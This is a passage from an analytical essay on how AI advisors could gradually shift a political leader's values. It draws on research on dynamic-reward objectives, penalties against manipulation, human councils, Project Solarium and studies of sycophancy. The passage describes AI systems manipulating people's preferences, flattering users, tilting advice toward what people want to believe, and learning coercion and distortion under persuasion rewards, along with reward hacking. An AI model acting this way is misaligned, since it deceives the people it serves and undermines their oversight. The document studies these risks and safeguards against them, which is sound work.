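The weight on the penalty for shifting the leader's preferences affects which advisor is chosen. Suppose policy A earns 10 points of approval and shifts the leader's weight on security by 0.20, policy B earns 8 points and shifts it by 0.02, and policy C, which only passes on unedited reports, earns 7 points and causes no shift. With a penalty weight of λ, their scores are 10 − 0.20λ, 8 − 0.02λ and 7. A scores highest when λ is below about 11, B when it is between about 11 and 50, and C when it is above 50. A low weight therefore permits the influence, while a very high weight favours an advisor that does hardly anything.

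### When the reward function can change

Most AI training assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed. In a Markov decision process, the standard model, an AI acts, the state of the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper replaces this with a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), in which the reward function can change too. A DR-MDP consists of

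- a set of states of the world, *S*
- a set of the person's possible cognitive states, Θ, which include preferences, beliefs and emotions
- a set of actions, *A*
- a transition function *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), which gives the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* and cognitive state θ to *s*′ and θ′
- a reward function *R*θ for each cognitive state.

For the head of government, θ could include her weight on security, and *a* could be the morning briefing. At a weight of 0.50, she would want her advisor to help defeat the surveillance bill, and at 0.70 she would want it to help pass the bill. The model can represent both judgements but can't determine which should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers to that question.

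| Objective | What the AI maximises | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Approval at each moment, by her preferences at that moment | It rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Approval of the whole period, by her preferences at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Approval by her preferences at the start | It can stop her from changing her mind, and can still cause unwanted changes |
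| Natural shifts reward | Approval by the preferences she would have had without the AI | It gives up on helping her improve on that course, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Approval at each moment, provided her preferences develop as they would without the AI | It may prevent the AI from doing anything useful |
| Myopic reward | Immediate approval only | It permits influence that pays off at once, and makes the AI less capable |
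| Privileged reward | Approval by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose them, and the AI may still lead her away from them |
| ParetoUD | An outcome that every version of her finds at least as good as having no AI | Often the only policy that qualifies is to do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to the final-reward objective, because raters judge answers after reading them. An answer can therefore score well by persuading the rater that it is good.

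The initial-reward objective seems safer, but serving someone's original goals can also change those goals. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one, even though he will hate it once he does. Similarly, a leader might ask for detailed briefings on terrorism, get exactly what she asked for, and come to care more about security as a result.

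Myopic training avoids rewarding slow manipulation, but rewarding short-term approval can still encourage clickbait, which people like at first and later distrust. Longer-term training can reveal that distrust, but it also makes slower forms of influence possible. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of time horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

ParetoUD combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability", the requirement that no version of the person is worse off than without the AI. If the leader would refuse the surveillance bill without an advisor, an advisor that led her to sign it would break this rule, because her original self values the bill at −1. If she would otherwise sign, an advisor that led her to refuse would also break it, because her later self, with a weight of 0.70, values the bill at +1.8. The advisor could stop her from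 signing a bill that gained 1 unit of security and lost 8 of liberty, which is harmful at both weights. But it could never change her decision on a bill that her earlier and later selves disagree about, which is where preference capture matters.

The paper finds that each of the eight objectives risks bad influence or excessive caution, even assuming the AI knows exactly what a person's preferences are and how they change.

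### Removing the incentive

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose training an AI so that it gains nothing from changing preferences, without penalising changes that happen anyway. They call such preferences "delicate", meaning designers can't easily say which ones are desirable and deliberately influencing them could do harm.

In an illustration of path-specific objectives, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point and a short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary robot pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. A path-specific objective calculates the reward as though the person were still on the path, so pushing them gains nothing and the robot takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the robot can still take the short route.

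Path-specific scoring would rate an advisor's work as though the leader's weight had stayed at 0.50. Suppose that 3 of policy A's 10 points come from her liking security briefings more after the shift, while none of B's 8 points depend on a shift. A would then score 7, and B would win without any penalty for shifting her preferences. But if all of A's points came from better forecasts and the shift was a side effect, A would still win and her weight would still shift by 0.20.

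In Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender, removing the incentive to shift users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Some drift continued because users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations caused some. The method is therefore safe only if a leader's preferences are stable enough to withstand unintended influence, which they may not be.

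The method also requires an estimate of how her preferences would develop without the advisor's influence. The researchers suggest basing this on a trusted alternative policy, a rule for natural change, or her preferences at a fixed time. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects required for the calculation, so developers would have to simulate the leader or make further assumptions.

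### Penalties for language models

Recent work on language models mostly penalises what an AI writes, which developers can observe, instead of how much a person changes. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) shows why instructions alone may not be enough. When the reward depended only on how far the AI shifted a recipient's beliefs, the AI learned to distort information and use coercion. Describing acceptable strategies in the prompt, or first training the model on well-behaved examples, helped initially, but models quickly returned to bad tactics during 100 steps of training. Those first trained on GPT-5.4-mini's examples still behaved better than models without that training. The paper also tests adding a penalty to the reward, with a weight of 0.3.

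A fixed list of penalties may miss new tactics. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynalize, a method that updates the list during training. A language model periodically reads the AI's answers and writes penalties for undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to score highly. A judge applies these penalties to every answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward but eventually lowered scores on outside tests. Dynalize allowed longer training and produced better results, including in conversations with several turns.

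A method like this could discourage an advisor from flattering the leader or exaggerating threats. Like a warden, the method would probably miss true but selective summaries unless it also compared months of briefings with the reports they were based on.

### Which baseline to use

The choice of baseline can change which policy a penalty favors. Suppose a terrorist attack would have raised the leader's weight on security by 0.10 even without an AI. Policy A's shift of 0.20 departs from that baseline by 0.10, and policy B's shift of 0.02 departs from it by 0.08, because B prevents most of the shift she would have made without an AI. B scores higher only if λ exceeds 100, compared with about 11 when the baseline was no change.

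The simplest baseline for the penalty is the leader's preferences when she took office, but this would discourage an advisor from helping her learn from events. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems that hold people strongly to their past preferences become less suitable as society changes. Updating the baseline each year would avoid this, but the new baseline would include any drift from the previous year.

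The random-recommender baseline doesn't suit a leader well, because no government briefs its leader with reports chosen at random. A more realistic baseline is a prediction of how she would have changed with human staff alone. But her staff have leanings too, and the penalty would treat their influence as natural. The prediction would also be hard to make for a leader who had used AI for years.

None of these baselines distinguishes a change she would welcome from one she would reject if told how it would come about. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in the DR-MDP, where people can judge outcomes but can't directly say whether they approve of moving from one set of preferences to another. *Constructive Alignment* adds such views as limits on what an AI may do. One limit requires that the person endorse the course of events, judging by their final preferences. A captured leader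 would endorse it, so this limit would need to be combined with her earlier judgement or a limit on total change.

### Whether a penalty blocks good arguments

A penalty on every preference shift would discourage an advisor from recommending the prison visits that made the minister in the earlier example care more about prisoners. At a penalty weight of 11, the advisor would lose 0.55 points for an argument that shifted the leader's preferences by 0.05. It would learn to leave the argument out unless it brought at least that much extra approval, and arguments against the leader's existing views may bring less.

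Training could instead penalise only manipulative methods, which would leave the advisor free to persuade the leader with good arguments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates manipulation from open persuasion much as Shen and colleagues do, but counts only deliberate subversion of honesty, transparency and autonomy as manipulation. Penalising manipulation in this sense addresses preference capture better than limiting all change in the leader's preferences. However, the penalty would not apply to an advisor that changed the leader's priorities without deliberately subverting anything, for example through a bias acquired in training.

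A developer could train the advisor with a strong penalty on manipulative methods and a weaker one on large total shifts in the leader's preferences. The leader could also name subjects on which she wants her views challenged, and the developer could exempt these from the weaker penalty. This would give her some say over which changes count as welcome, but the suggestion is untested.

### Measuring a leader's values over years

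Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulations used 10,000 records of artificial users' choices. A government has one leader, who makes relatively few major decisions, often under pressure from courts, coalition partners or allies. If she signs a security bill to keep her coalition together, a model that assumes she chooses what she likes will overestimate how much she values security. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, similarly distinguish people's internal states from the behaviour a system can observe.

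Officials could instead ask her to settle hypothetical dilemmas each year. Suppose the share she decides in favour of security rises from 50% to 70% over two years, and each round contains 40 new dilemmas. If her answers are independent, the standard error of the change is about 11 percentage points, so even this change would be hard to distinguish from chance. Detecting a 5-point change at about two standard errors would require 800 dilemmas per round. Repeating the same questions would reduce the noise, but she might remember her earlier answers and try to match them.

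The wording of a question can also change the leader's answer. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people judged the same medical treatment differently when it was described by its survival rate rather than its death rate. The paper also distinguishes immediate wants, practical goals, personal commitments and abstract values, which can change separately. A leader might remain committed to liberty in the abstract while becoming more willing to approve new surveillance measures, so the questions would have to cover specific trade-offs as well as principles.

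A detailed record of her values would also help anyone who wanted to manipulate her. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalised AI but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually turns its own objectives into the user's preferences. Officials could reduce this risk by keeping the record separate from the advisor and giving developers only the overall penalty score.

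### Who sets the penalty

At present, the developer would usually choose the baseline and the penalty weight, because it controls the training. It would have a commercial reason to choose a low weight, since the penalty reduced engagement by almost a third in Carroll and colleagues' simulations. The choice of baseline is also political. If the baseline treats growing concern about security as natural and growing concern about liberty as a departure, the advisor would resist the second change more than the first, and the leader might never see the setting that caused this.

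A government that trained its own version of an open model could choose the penalty's baseline and weight itself. Officials might then choose them to preserve the preferences they wanted the leader to have, and the leader might ask for a weaker penalty after her preferences had shifted. She could reduce both risks by approving the settings before she first used the advisor. If an outside developer trained the advisor, the contract could require the developer to disclose both settings, list the behaviours it penalised and report every later change.

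## Human councils between the AI and the decision

Training penalties and wardens still leave the leader alone with her AI advisor. A human council adds other people, whether a cabinet, a national security council or any other group that discusses a major decision with the leader before she makes it. Governments used councils long before AI, so there is a historical record of when they correct a leader and when they go along with her. The evidence on councils that use AI themselves is newer and much more limited.

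### What people can add

Suppose the head of government is about to sign the surveillance bill after her views have drifted for two years. Her finance minister has worked with her for 15 years and remembers her opposing a milder bill. He can remind her of the speech she gave and ask what has changed. He has ambitions, and his memory may be selective, but it doesn't come from the AI that has been briefing her.

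He also leads part of her party, so she can't easily dismiss him. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* explains why this matters in a more extreme setting, where AI has helped a few people gain control of the future. A lone ruler might hear only from people who depend on her and won't argue for values she doesn't already hold. Several powerholders with different ideologies could challenge one another. Forethought guesses, based on judgement rather than data, that most of this benefit comes from moving from one powerholder to somewhere between 10 and 100. The benefit disappears if the powerholders avoid one another and spend their time with sycophantic AIs.

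Finally, people can refuse. A minister can vote against the bill, decline to sign it or resign. A council with the power to delay decisions can protect the leader's earlier aims even when she no longer shares them. But it could also use that power to block a leader who had changed her mind for good reasons, and its members may care more about their own aims than hers.

### Multiple advocacy

The best-known design for such a body comes from the political scientist Alexander George, whose *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972) proposed that advisors with real differences argue before the leader under a neutral manager. The leader must ensure that the advocates cover the range of options, compensate for differences in their resources, and correct faults in the process before they affect her choice. George identified nine such faults. In one, advisors settle their disagreements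 privately and present a unanimous recommendation. In another, the leader depends on a single channel of information, as does a leader who starts every day with one AI's summary.

Renshon and Renshon (2008), in *Foreign Policy Decision Making*, list the conditions that the scheme requires:

- The advocates hold sufficiently different views, with no major gaps between them in influence, competence, information, analytical support or bargaining skill.
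- The leader takes part, monitoring and regulating the debate.
- There is enough time for real argument.

The surveillance bill could easily fail the first condition, because an interior minister with a thousand officials would face a civil liberties commissioner with ten. The manager, whom George called the custodian, could lend the commissioner analysts or give her more time to speak. The leader acts as a magistrate, who hears the advocates and then decides.

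George wanted to separate the custodian's job from four others: advising the president on policy, defending existing policy in public, protecting the president's political power, and carrying out decisions. Someone who wants a particular policy to win has a reason to manage the debate unfairly. An AI that selects what the leader reads and also recommends what she should do combines two of the roles George wanted to separate.

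Destler's *Comment* (1972) replied that George had defined the custodian's role carefully but paid little attention to how anyone would gain enough influence to perform it. George's example was Robert Cutler, President Dwight Eisenhower's national security assistant, but Destler thought Cutler had been far less influential than the scheme required. Destler also quoted a warning from Theodore Sorensen, an aide to President John F. Kennedy, that a president who chooses between pieces of advice also chooses between advisors. Rejecting a minister's advice may damage the minister's authority, so a president may follow the advice for reasons unrelated to its merits.

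Moens (1988), in *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, tested the scheme on four foreign policy issues from President Jimmy Carter's first two years, when his administration came close to George's design. Moens found the basic principles sound, but the procedure did not produce several options when the advisors already thought alike. The custodian could then improve the debate by joining it, which George had advised against. *The Role of the National Security Advisor and the 2006 Iraq Strategy Review* (2014) reached a similar conclusion about Stephen Hadley, President George W. Bush's national security advisor, who managed the review fairly while also promoting new policy ideas.

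*The Polythink Syndrome* argues that too much disagreement also leads to poor decisions, and that presidents' advisory groups are often fragmented and divisive. Thirty years after his original article, George reviewed the evidence with Eric Stern in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002). They concluded that the practices had helped to uncover avoidable errors, but that governments had applied them too unevenly for easy evaluation. All this evidence comes from case studies, so no one knows what the same presidents would have decided without the procedure.

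### Project Solarium

When Eisenhower took office in January 1953, he inherited an expensive Cold War strategy, and his officials disagreed about whether to continue it. In May, he and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, met in the White House solarium and decided to have three teams develop competing strategies.

| Team | Chair | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| A | George Kennan, diplomat | Contain Soviet expansion, mainly by political and economic means |
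| B | James McCormack, Air Force general | Draw a line and threaten general war if Soviet forces crossed it |
| C | Richard Conolly, Navy admiral | Push back Soviet power, including in Eastern Europe |

*Project Solarium* (Smith, Clayton and Bray, 2025) describes how a separate panel of experts wrote detailed instructions so that the strategies would be distinct and coherent. Each team had seven members, received the same documents and briefings, and had to make the strongest case for its own strategy, covering costs, casualties, allies, timetables and what Congress would need to do. Kennan had already championed containment under the previous president, so at least one chair was defending a policy he believed in.

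The teams worked in secret for about six weeks at the National War College in Washington. The plan attached to Eisenhower's *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State* (1953) matched members to each strategy. For example, Team B needed people who understood how Communist governments reacted, and Team C needed people with experience of subversion. The plan also scheduled two rehearsals in front of the panel, which would criticise the first. Smith, Clayton and Bray write that the teams worked independently until they presented their arguments, but the plan called for frequent joint sessions to exchange ideas, so the teams were probably not completely isolated.

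Eisenhower set aside a full day, 16 July, for the results. Cutler's *Memorandum for the Record by the Special Assistant to the President* records that Eisenhower wanted to start at 8:30 a.m., give each team two hours and hold all questions until the end. According to Cutler's account in the State Department's *Minutes of the 155th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), Eisenhower then praised the presentations and thought that their similarities mattered more than their differences. He also warned that demanding more of a free people than they wanted to give would require more and more controls, until the country lost the liberty it was trying to save.

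He then asked the teams to combine their best features into one policy, and they refused. Teams A and C disagreed most strongly. They said they could compromise on a "watered-down position" but could not really agree to it. When Cutler reported this, Eisenhower "seemed very put out". Lay (1953) recorded the underlying dispute in *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary*. Team A thought the Soviet Union might change if its power receded, while Team C thought it would not fall apart by itself and the United States had to shake it apart.

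The refusal shows the value of members with their own standing, because a less confident group might have given the president the agreement he asked for. But the teams had no veto. Council staff summarised their reports, and a planning board turned them into a new strategy, NSC 162/2, by October. It kept containment and relied heavily on nuclear weapons as a cheaper deterrent than large conventional forces.

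Historians disagree about how much Solarium achieved. In *Solarium at 70*, Hudson (2023) reports that many scholars credit it with shaping Eisenhower's strategy, and that one of them, Michael Gallagher, valued it for slowing the decision down and exposing the assumptions behind it. But Ionut Popescu points out that defence costs kept rising, which Eisenhower had not intended. According to the National Park Service, America's nuclear arsenal grew from 1,000 weapons in 1953 to more than 18,000 by 1961. Hudson also shows that Solarium's reputation grew mainly after the government declassified the documents in the 1980s, and that participants' favourable recollections helped.

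Eisenhower may have learned less from the exercise than his officials did. Robert Bowie, who then directed policy planning at the State Department, recalled that the president wanted them to hear him say "this is the way it's going to be". A captured leader could use a similar exercise to win support for preferences that an AI had given her. The risk would be smaller if she wrote down her priorities before the teams began and someone else chose the strategies.

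The president spent about a day on the project at the start and another at the end, and checked in occasionally in between. The 21 team members each spent six weeks on it, or about two and a half working years in total. That much staff time is practical for a strategy meant to last a decade, but not for every surveillance bill. Hudson found no later president known to have repeated the exercise.

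### Deliberation in the missile crisis

In October 1962, Kennedy had only days to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Renshon and Renshon describe his first reaction as emotional. He then ordered more reconnaissance flights, questioned his advisors and considered options from diplomacy to invasion. An air strike had looked likely on the first day, but after almost a week he announced a naval blockade.

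The week of deliberation gave Kennedy time to find an option less likely to start a war, but it also gave Soviet crews in Cuba time to prepare the missiles. He could wait that long partly because the public did not yet know about them. He had decided early on that the United States could not accept the missiles, so his advisors mostly debated how to remove them. A council that discusses only how to achieve the leader's aims may not notice that an AI has changed those aims.

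### Devil's advocates

Eighteen months before the missile crisis, Kennedy's advisors had seemed unanimously confident about the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which failed within days. The psychologist Irving Janis made the decision to invade a leading example in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He defined groupthink as a tendency in close-knit groups to value agreement over a realistic assessment of the options. Members keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for consent and pressure anyone who dissents.

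Later tests supported part of this theory. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) rated how American presidents had handled 19 international crises and found that better procedures tended to go with better outcomes. However, they relied on histories written by people who knew how each crisis had ended. In a laboratory experiment, Flowers (1977) found that groups produced more solutions and used more of the available facts when their leader encouraged open discussion. Whether the members already knew one another made little difference. This suggests the leader's behaviour may matter more than how close the group is.

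After the Bay of Pigs, Robert Kennedy suggested to his brother that someone always argue the opposite case. Experiments generally support this idea. Schwenk's 1990 review of them found that groups or individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better decisions than those who received only an expert's recommendation. Of the comparisons in these experiments, this is the closest to a leader with one AI advisor. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that structured conflict led to better recommendations than seeking consensus, but that consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to work together again.

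Sincere dissent seems to work better still. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that groups produced more and better solutions when one member believed the minority view than when a member played devil's advocate. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for what they already believed, perhaps because they felt they had considered the other side without having to take it seriously. Renshon and Renshon add that true dissenters will look for allies and try to overturn the majority, while someone playing a role probably won't.

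Leaders can also sideline dissenters of either kind. President Lyndon Johnson reportedly marginalised George Ball, who opposed escalation in Vietnam. Carter held the final meeting on the failed mission to rescue American hostages in Iran just after its one sceptic, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, left town. The head of government could do the same by holding the meeting on her bill while the finance minister was abroad, unless the rules required him to attend or send a written statement.

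Israel's military intelligence service dismissed signs of the Egyptian and Syrian attack that began the 1973 war. Afterwards it set up a small permanent unit to challenge its own assessments. Experienced officers in the unit write papers that argue against the prevailing view and can send them directly to senior decision-makers. They have access that a junior analyst would lack, but nobody has to act on what they write. Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023 still surprised Israel, although the unit's head had reportedly warned that a confrontation might be near.

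### AI as a dissenter and mediator

When an AI dissents, it is only playing devil's advocate, because it has no position to lose and no allies to gather. But it can still help a group use what its members know. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 138 groups of three had to choose the best job candidate. All three members knew some of the facts, and each also knew facts the others didn't, so a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them.

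In some groups choosing a candidate, an AI summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and played devil's advocate. With the AI, 56.5% of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. The AI improved results whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Because the AI did all three jobs at once, the result doesn't show how much the devil's advocacy contributed. The task also had a right answer, unlike a choice between security and liberty.

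An AI dissenter may make it easier for a junior official to speak. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a study of groups with junior members, one junior said that with the AI present, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But participants described the AI's effect on final decisions as subtle, and another junior doubted that it was worth the mental effort. The study did not test its hypothesis that moderate challenge could improve decisions and satisfaction, while too much could overload the group and make members stop using the AI.

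Other researchers have used AI to help people find common ground. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants write down their opinions on a political question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how strongly each participant would endorse them. Participants then criticise the top-ranked statement, and the system revises it.

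The evaluation involved 5,734 people in Britain, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that groups were less divided afterwards. The AI's first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their size, and the revised ones gave the minority extra weight.

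Reducing division helps when citizens need a common position, but it could be harmful in a council that is supposed to notice a change in the leader. If six ministers have come to accept the surveillance bill and one remembers why the leader used to oppose it, a well-written joint statement may reduce his objection to half a sentence. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a related criticism by Volpe (2025) that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own views. A council might do better with a tool such as Pol.is, which has people vote on one another's statements and maps where they disagree.

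Some newer proposals would have AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes this because AI mediators like the Habermas Machine save human mediators' time but not that of participants, who must still read, write and return to the discussion. Delegation might suit a consultation with thousands of citizens, but in a cabinet it would remove much of what ministers add, because an AI representative can't resign and may share the leanings of the leader's own AI advisor.

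### When the council uses the leader's AI

Council members who consult the leader's AI before a meeting may arrive with the same facts, omissions and priorities. Suppose the AI has moved the head of government's weight on security from 0.50 to 0.70 and the finance minister's from 0.50 to 0.65. If the minister's weight had stayed at 0.50, he would have noticed a difference of 0.20 between his view and hers. Instead he sees a difference of 0.05, and he too thinks the bill is worth signing. Moens's finding about like-minded advisors applies here, because a fair debate between the two would not produce a case against the bill.

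A simple model shows how the same thing can happen with facts. Seven council members estimate how much security the bill would add. Their own errors are independent and each has a variance of 1. The AI's error also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to theirs. If each member gives the AI's estimate a weight of *s* and their own a weight of 1 − *s*, the error variance of one member's estimate is *s*² + (1 − *s*)². For the council's average, it is

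*s*² + (1 − *s*)²/7.

Averaging reduces the members' own errors but leaves the AI's error untouched, because everyone has the same one.

| Weight on the AI | Error variance of each member | Error variance of the council | Independent people who would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 7 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

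Light use of the AI does no harm in this model. But each member's own estimate is most accurate when they give the AI a weight of 0.50, and at that weight the council's estimate is only half as good as it would be without the AI. Every minister could therefore reasonably rely on the AI while the council became a worse check. If the AI were much more accurate than the ministers, relying on it heavily could improve the council's factual estimates, but it would not help them judge how much liberty is worth.

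Solarium is somewhat reassuring because its teams started from identical briefings and still could not agree. People who share the same information can reach different opinions if they have different convictions or different cases to defend, but they can still all be missing the same facts. Hudson cites Gallagher's finding that the intelligence was incomplete and that the teams' experts filled the gaps with their own speculation. People with different backgrounds probably fill gaps differently, whereas an AI that fills them for everyone may do so the same way each time.

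Governments are already adopting shared AI systems. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the US Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the federal personnel office use Grok to varying degrees. AI material can also reach a council through ordinary reports. In an October 2026 letter, House Judiciary Democrats cite a CNN story about an intelligence report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military was preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the intelligence report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. A council that discussed only the finished report might have approved the operation unanimously.

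Members could reduce these risks by writing down their views before consulting any AI, and then using different systems from the leader's. At least one member could work only from original documents and human staff. Members should also tell one another which systems they used and what they asked. Bryson recommends stating where knowledge comes from so that others can check it. On hard problems, she asks several people from different academic backgrounds and, when she uses AI, tries several independent models, preferably from different countries. These steps would not restore a minister's earlier priorities if they had already drifted, so the council also needs members who have hardly used the leader's advisor.

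### Records and access

Council members can't judge an AI's influence on the leader without knowing what it told her. In the United States, the Presidential Records Act of 1978 covers material that the president or his immediate staff create or receive in the course of activities related to official duties. House Judiciary Democrats argue in a letter that this includes a president's exchanges with chatbots. A president who asks a chatbot about an invasion, for example, creates the prompt and receives the answer. The Democrats conclude that both belong to the United States and that the White House must preserve them, whichever chatbot it used.

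The wording of the law supports this reading, but a letter from two members of Congress doesn't settle the matter. Wilkinson reports that the National Archives' guidance to federal agencies is to keep AI exchanges they rely on for decisions or official business. The agencies decide when use goes beyond personal convenience, which leaves many cases unclear. A president could similarly describe a long conversation with a chatbot as private curiosity. If he used a visitor's phone, the White House might not have a copy.

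Raskin and Garcia also asked for a closed briefing on how the White House stores AI exchanges, who can see them and what its contracts with AI companies require. Records of these exchanges could show what Trump asked Grok about Venezuela, how he worded it, and whether he asked before or after he discussed an attack with his officials, but they couldn't prove that the answer changed his mind.

A council member would learn more from two years of a head of government's briefings than from any one conversation. The member could compare the briefings with the original reports, as a warden might, and review the leader's own questions. If she used to ask how a surveillance measure would limit liberty and now asks only how soon it can start, the council may notice the change before she makes a major decision.

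Preserving records doesn't by itself let anyone see them in time to prevent a mistake. Under American law, the public generally has to wait at least five years after a president leaves office, and the president can restrict some records for up to 12 years. Congress can sometimes see them sooner. These rules help historians and investigators more than they help colleagues who might still be able to intervene.

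Giving the whole council immediate access would create other problems. The records would be valuable to foreign spies and political rivals, and a leader who expected colleagues to read every question might stop admitting doubts or switch to a private account. Smith, Clayton and Bray point out that Solarium's secrecy let officials speak freely. As a compromise, two long-serving council members could read the exchanges each month and be required to raise any concerns first with the leader and then with the full council. She would have to grant this access before first using the advisor, and the rules would have to prevent her from withdrawing it alone.

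## Which safeguards last under rivalry, haste and the leader's own wishes

A head of government may come to regret letting two colleagues read her AI exchanges, or adopting a warden that interrupts her or a debate she has to read before every major decision. Safeguards work only while people keep using them, and her liking for agreement, a shortage of time and rivals who do without safeguards all make that harder.

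### How people choose an advisor

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often AI systems side with the people who consult them. On 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, 11 leading models endorsed the user's actions 47% more often than human advisors did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In 51% of cases, the models said the poster was not at fault.

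They then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people in all. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's response to it. In the second, they spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Some participants got a sycophantic AI and others did not. The sycophantic AI strengthened people's belief that they were in the right by about 2 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and 1 point in the real ones. It also made them less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about 1.5 points in the imagined disputes and 0.5 in the real ones. Yet participants rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

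Participants' personality, background and attitudes to AI made little difference to these effects. This is some reason to doubt that political experience would protect a leader, although no one took part as a politician and each participant had only one session. One likely cause of the effects is that the sycophantic AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. In a leader's case, the missing point of view might belong to a coalition partner or a neighbouring state.

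An AI advisor can disagree with a leader and still flatter her. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they think they did something wrong. An AI that disagrees contradicts and flatters them at the same time. A head of government who counted how often her advisor disagreed with her could therefore wrongly conclude that it was independent.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that has more information than the person it advises, and whose objective combines accuracy with how well off that person believes they are. The AI therefore tilts its advice towards what the person would like to believe. People who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information, and their political preferences begin to distort their factual beliefs. Even people who anticipate the tilt and filter out the predictable part learn less, because the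 AI's messages respond less to the facts.

The surveillance bill illustrates why filtering isn't enough. Suppose the advisor adds 2 units to every estimate of the security gain because the leader hopes the bill will work. If the leader knows this, she can subtract 2. But if the advisor also answers "about 8" whether the true gain is 5 or 7, she can't work out which it is by subtracting.

In the model, better-informed people receive more informative and less tilted advice, which favours a leader with good staff. The tilt also does the least harm to people who already believe what they want to be true. It does more harm to a leader who wants a surveillance programme to work but suspects that it doesn't than to one who is sure that it does. Officials could look for the tilt by asking the advisor the same question about a bill in four versions, in which the leader either wants the bill or doesn't,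 and either expects it to work or doubts it. Egorov and Sonin show that varying preferences and beliefs separately can reveal how far the answers respond to the facts, even when nobody can vary the facts.

But people do not always choose the advisor that agrees with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them three AI advisors' answers to eight everyday dilemmas. One recommended the option the participant's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared less about. The third advisor reasoned from the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. For example, it might tell a devoted parent to take a promotion because the money would help the children.

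Participants choosing whom to ask for advice picked the third advisor 40% of the time. That was about 8 points more often than the advisor that matched both their reasons and their favoured decision, and 10 points more often than the one that matched only the decision. The preference weakened when they considered using the advisors for new tasks. Participants also became warier as the AI's role grew, with 12% rejecting all three as consultants and 38% refusing to let any of them act on their behalf.

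This result is more consistent with the sycophancy experiments than it first appears. Cheng and colleagues' participants were defending things they had done, for which most people want support, whereas Park and colleagues' participants saw three answers side by side while weighing a choice they had yet to make. A leader may thus welcome disagreement before she decides and resent it afterwards, which is a reason to hold debates and council meetings early.

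It also suggests how a dissenting advisor could keep her attention. An advisor that opposes the bill might argue that mass surveillance will weaken security by making informants distrust the police. She is more likely to keep consulting it than one that lectures her on liberty. But an advisor with a hidden aim could use the same method to lead her to almost any conclusion, by arguing from her own convictions.

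### Yes-men and loyal viziers

Long before AI advisors existed, economists explained why subordinates agree with their superiors. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considers a firm that pays workers according to a supervisor's opinion of their work. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* summarises the basic model. A boss who has a rough idea of some number needs a better estimate, and wants to reward an employee for working hard to find out more. But if nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee's report only by how close it comes to the boss's own estimate. An employee who can guess that estimate does best to shade the report towards it.

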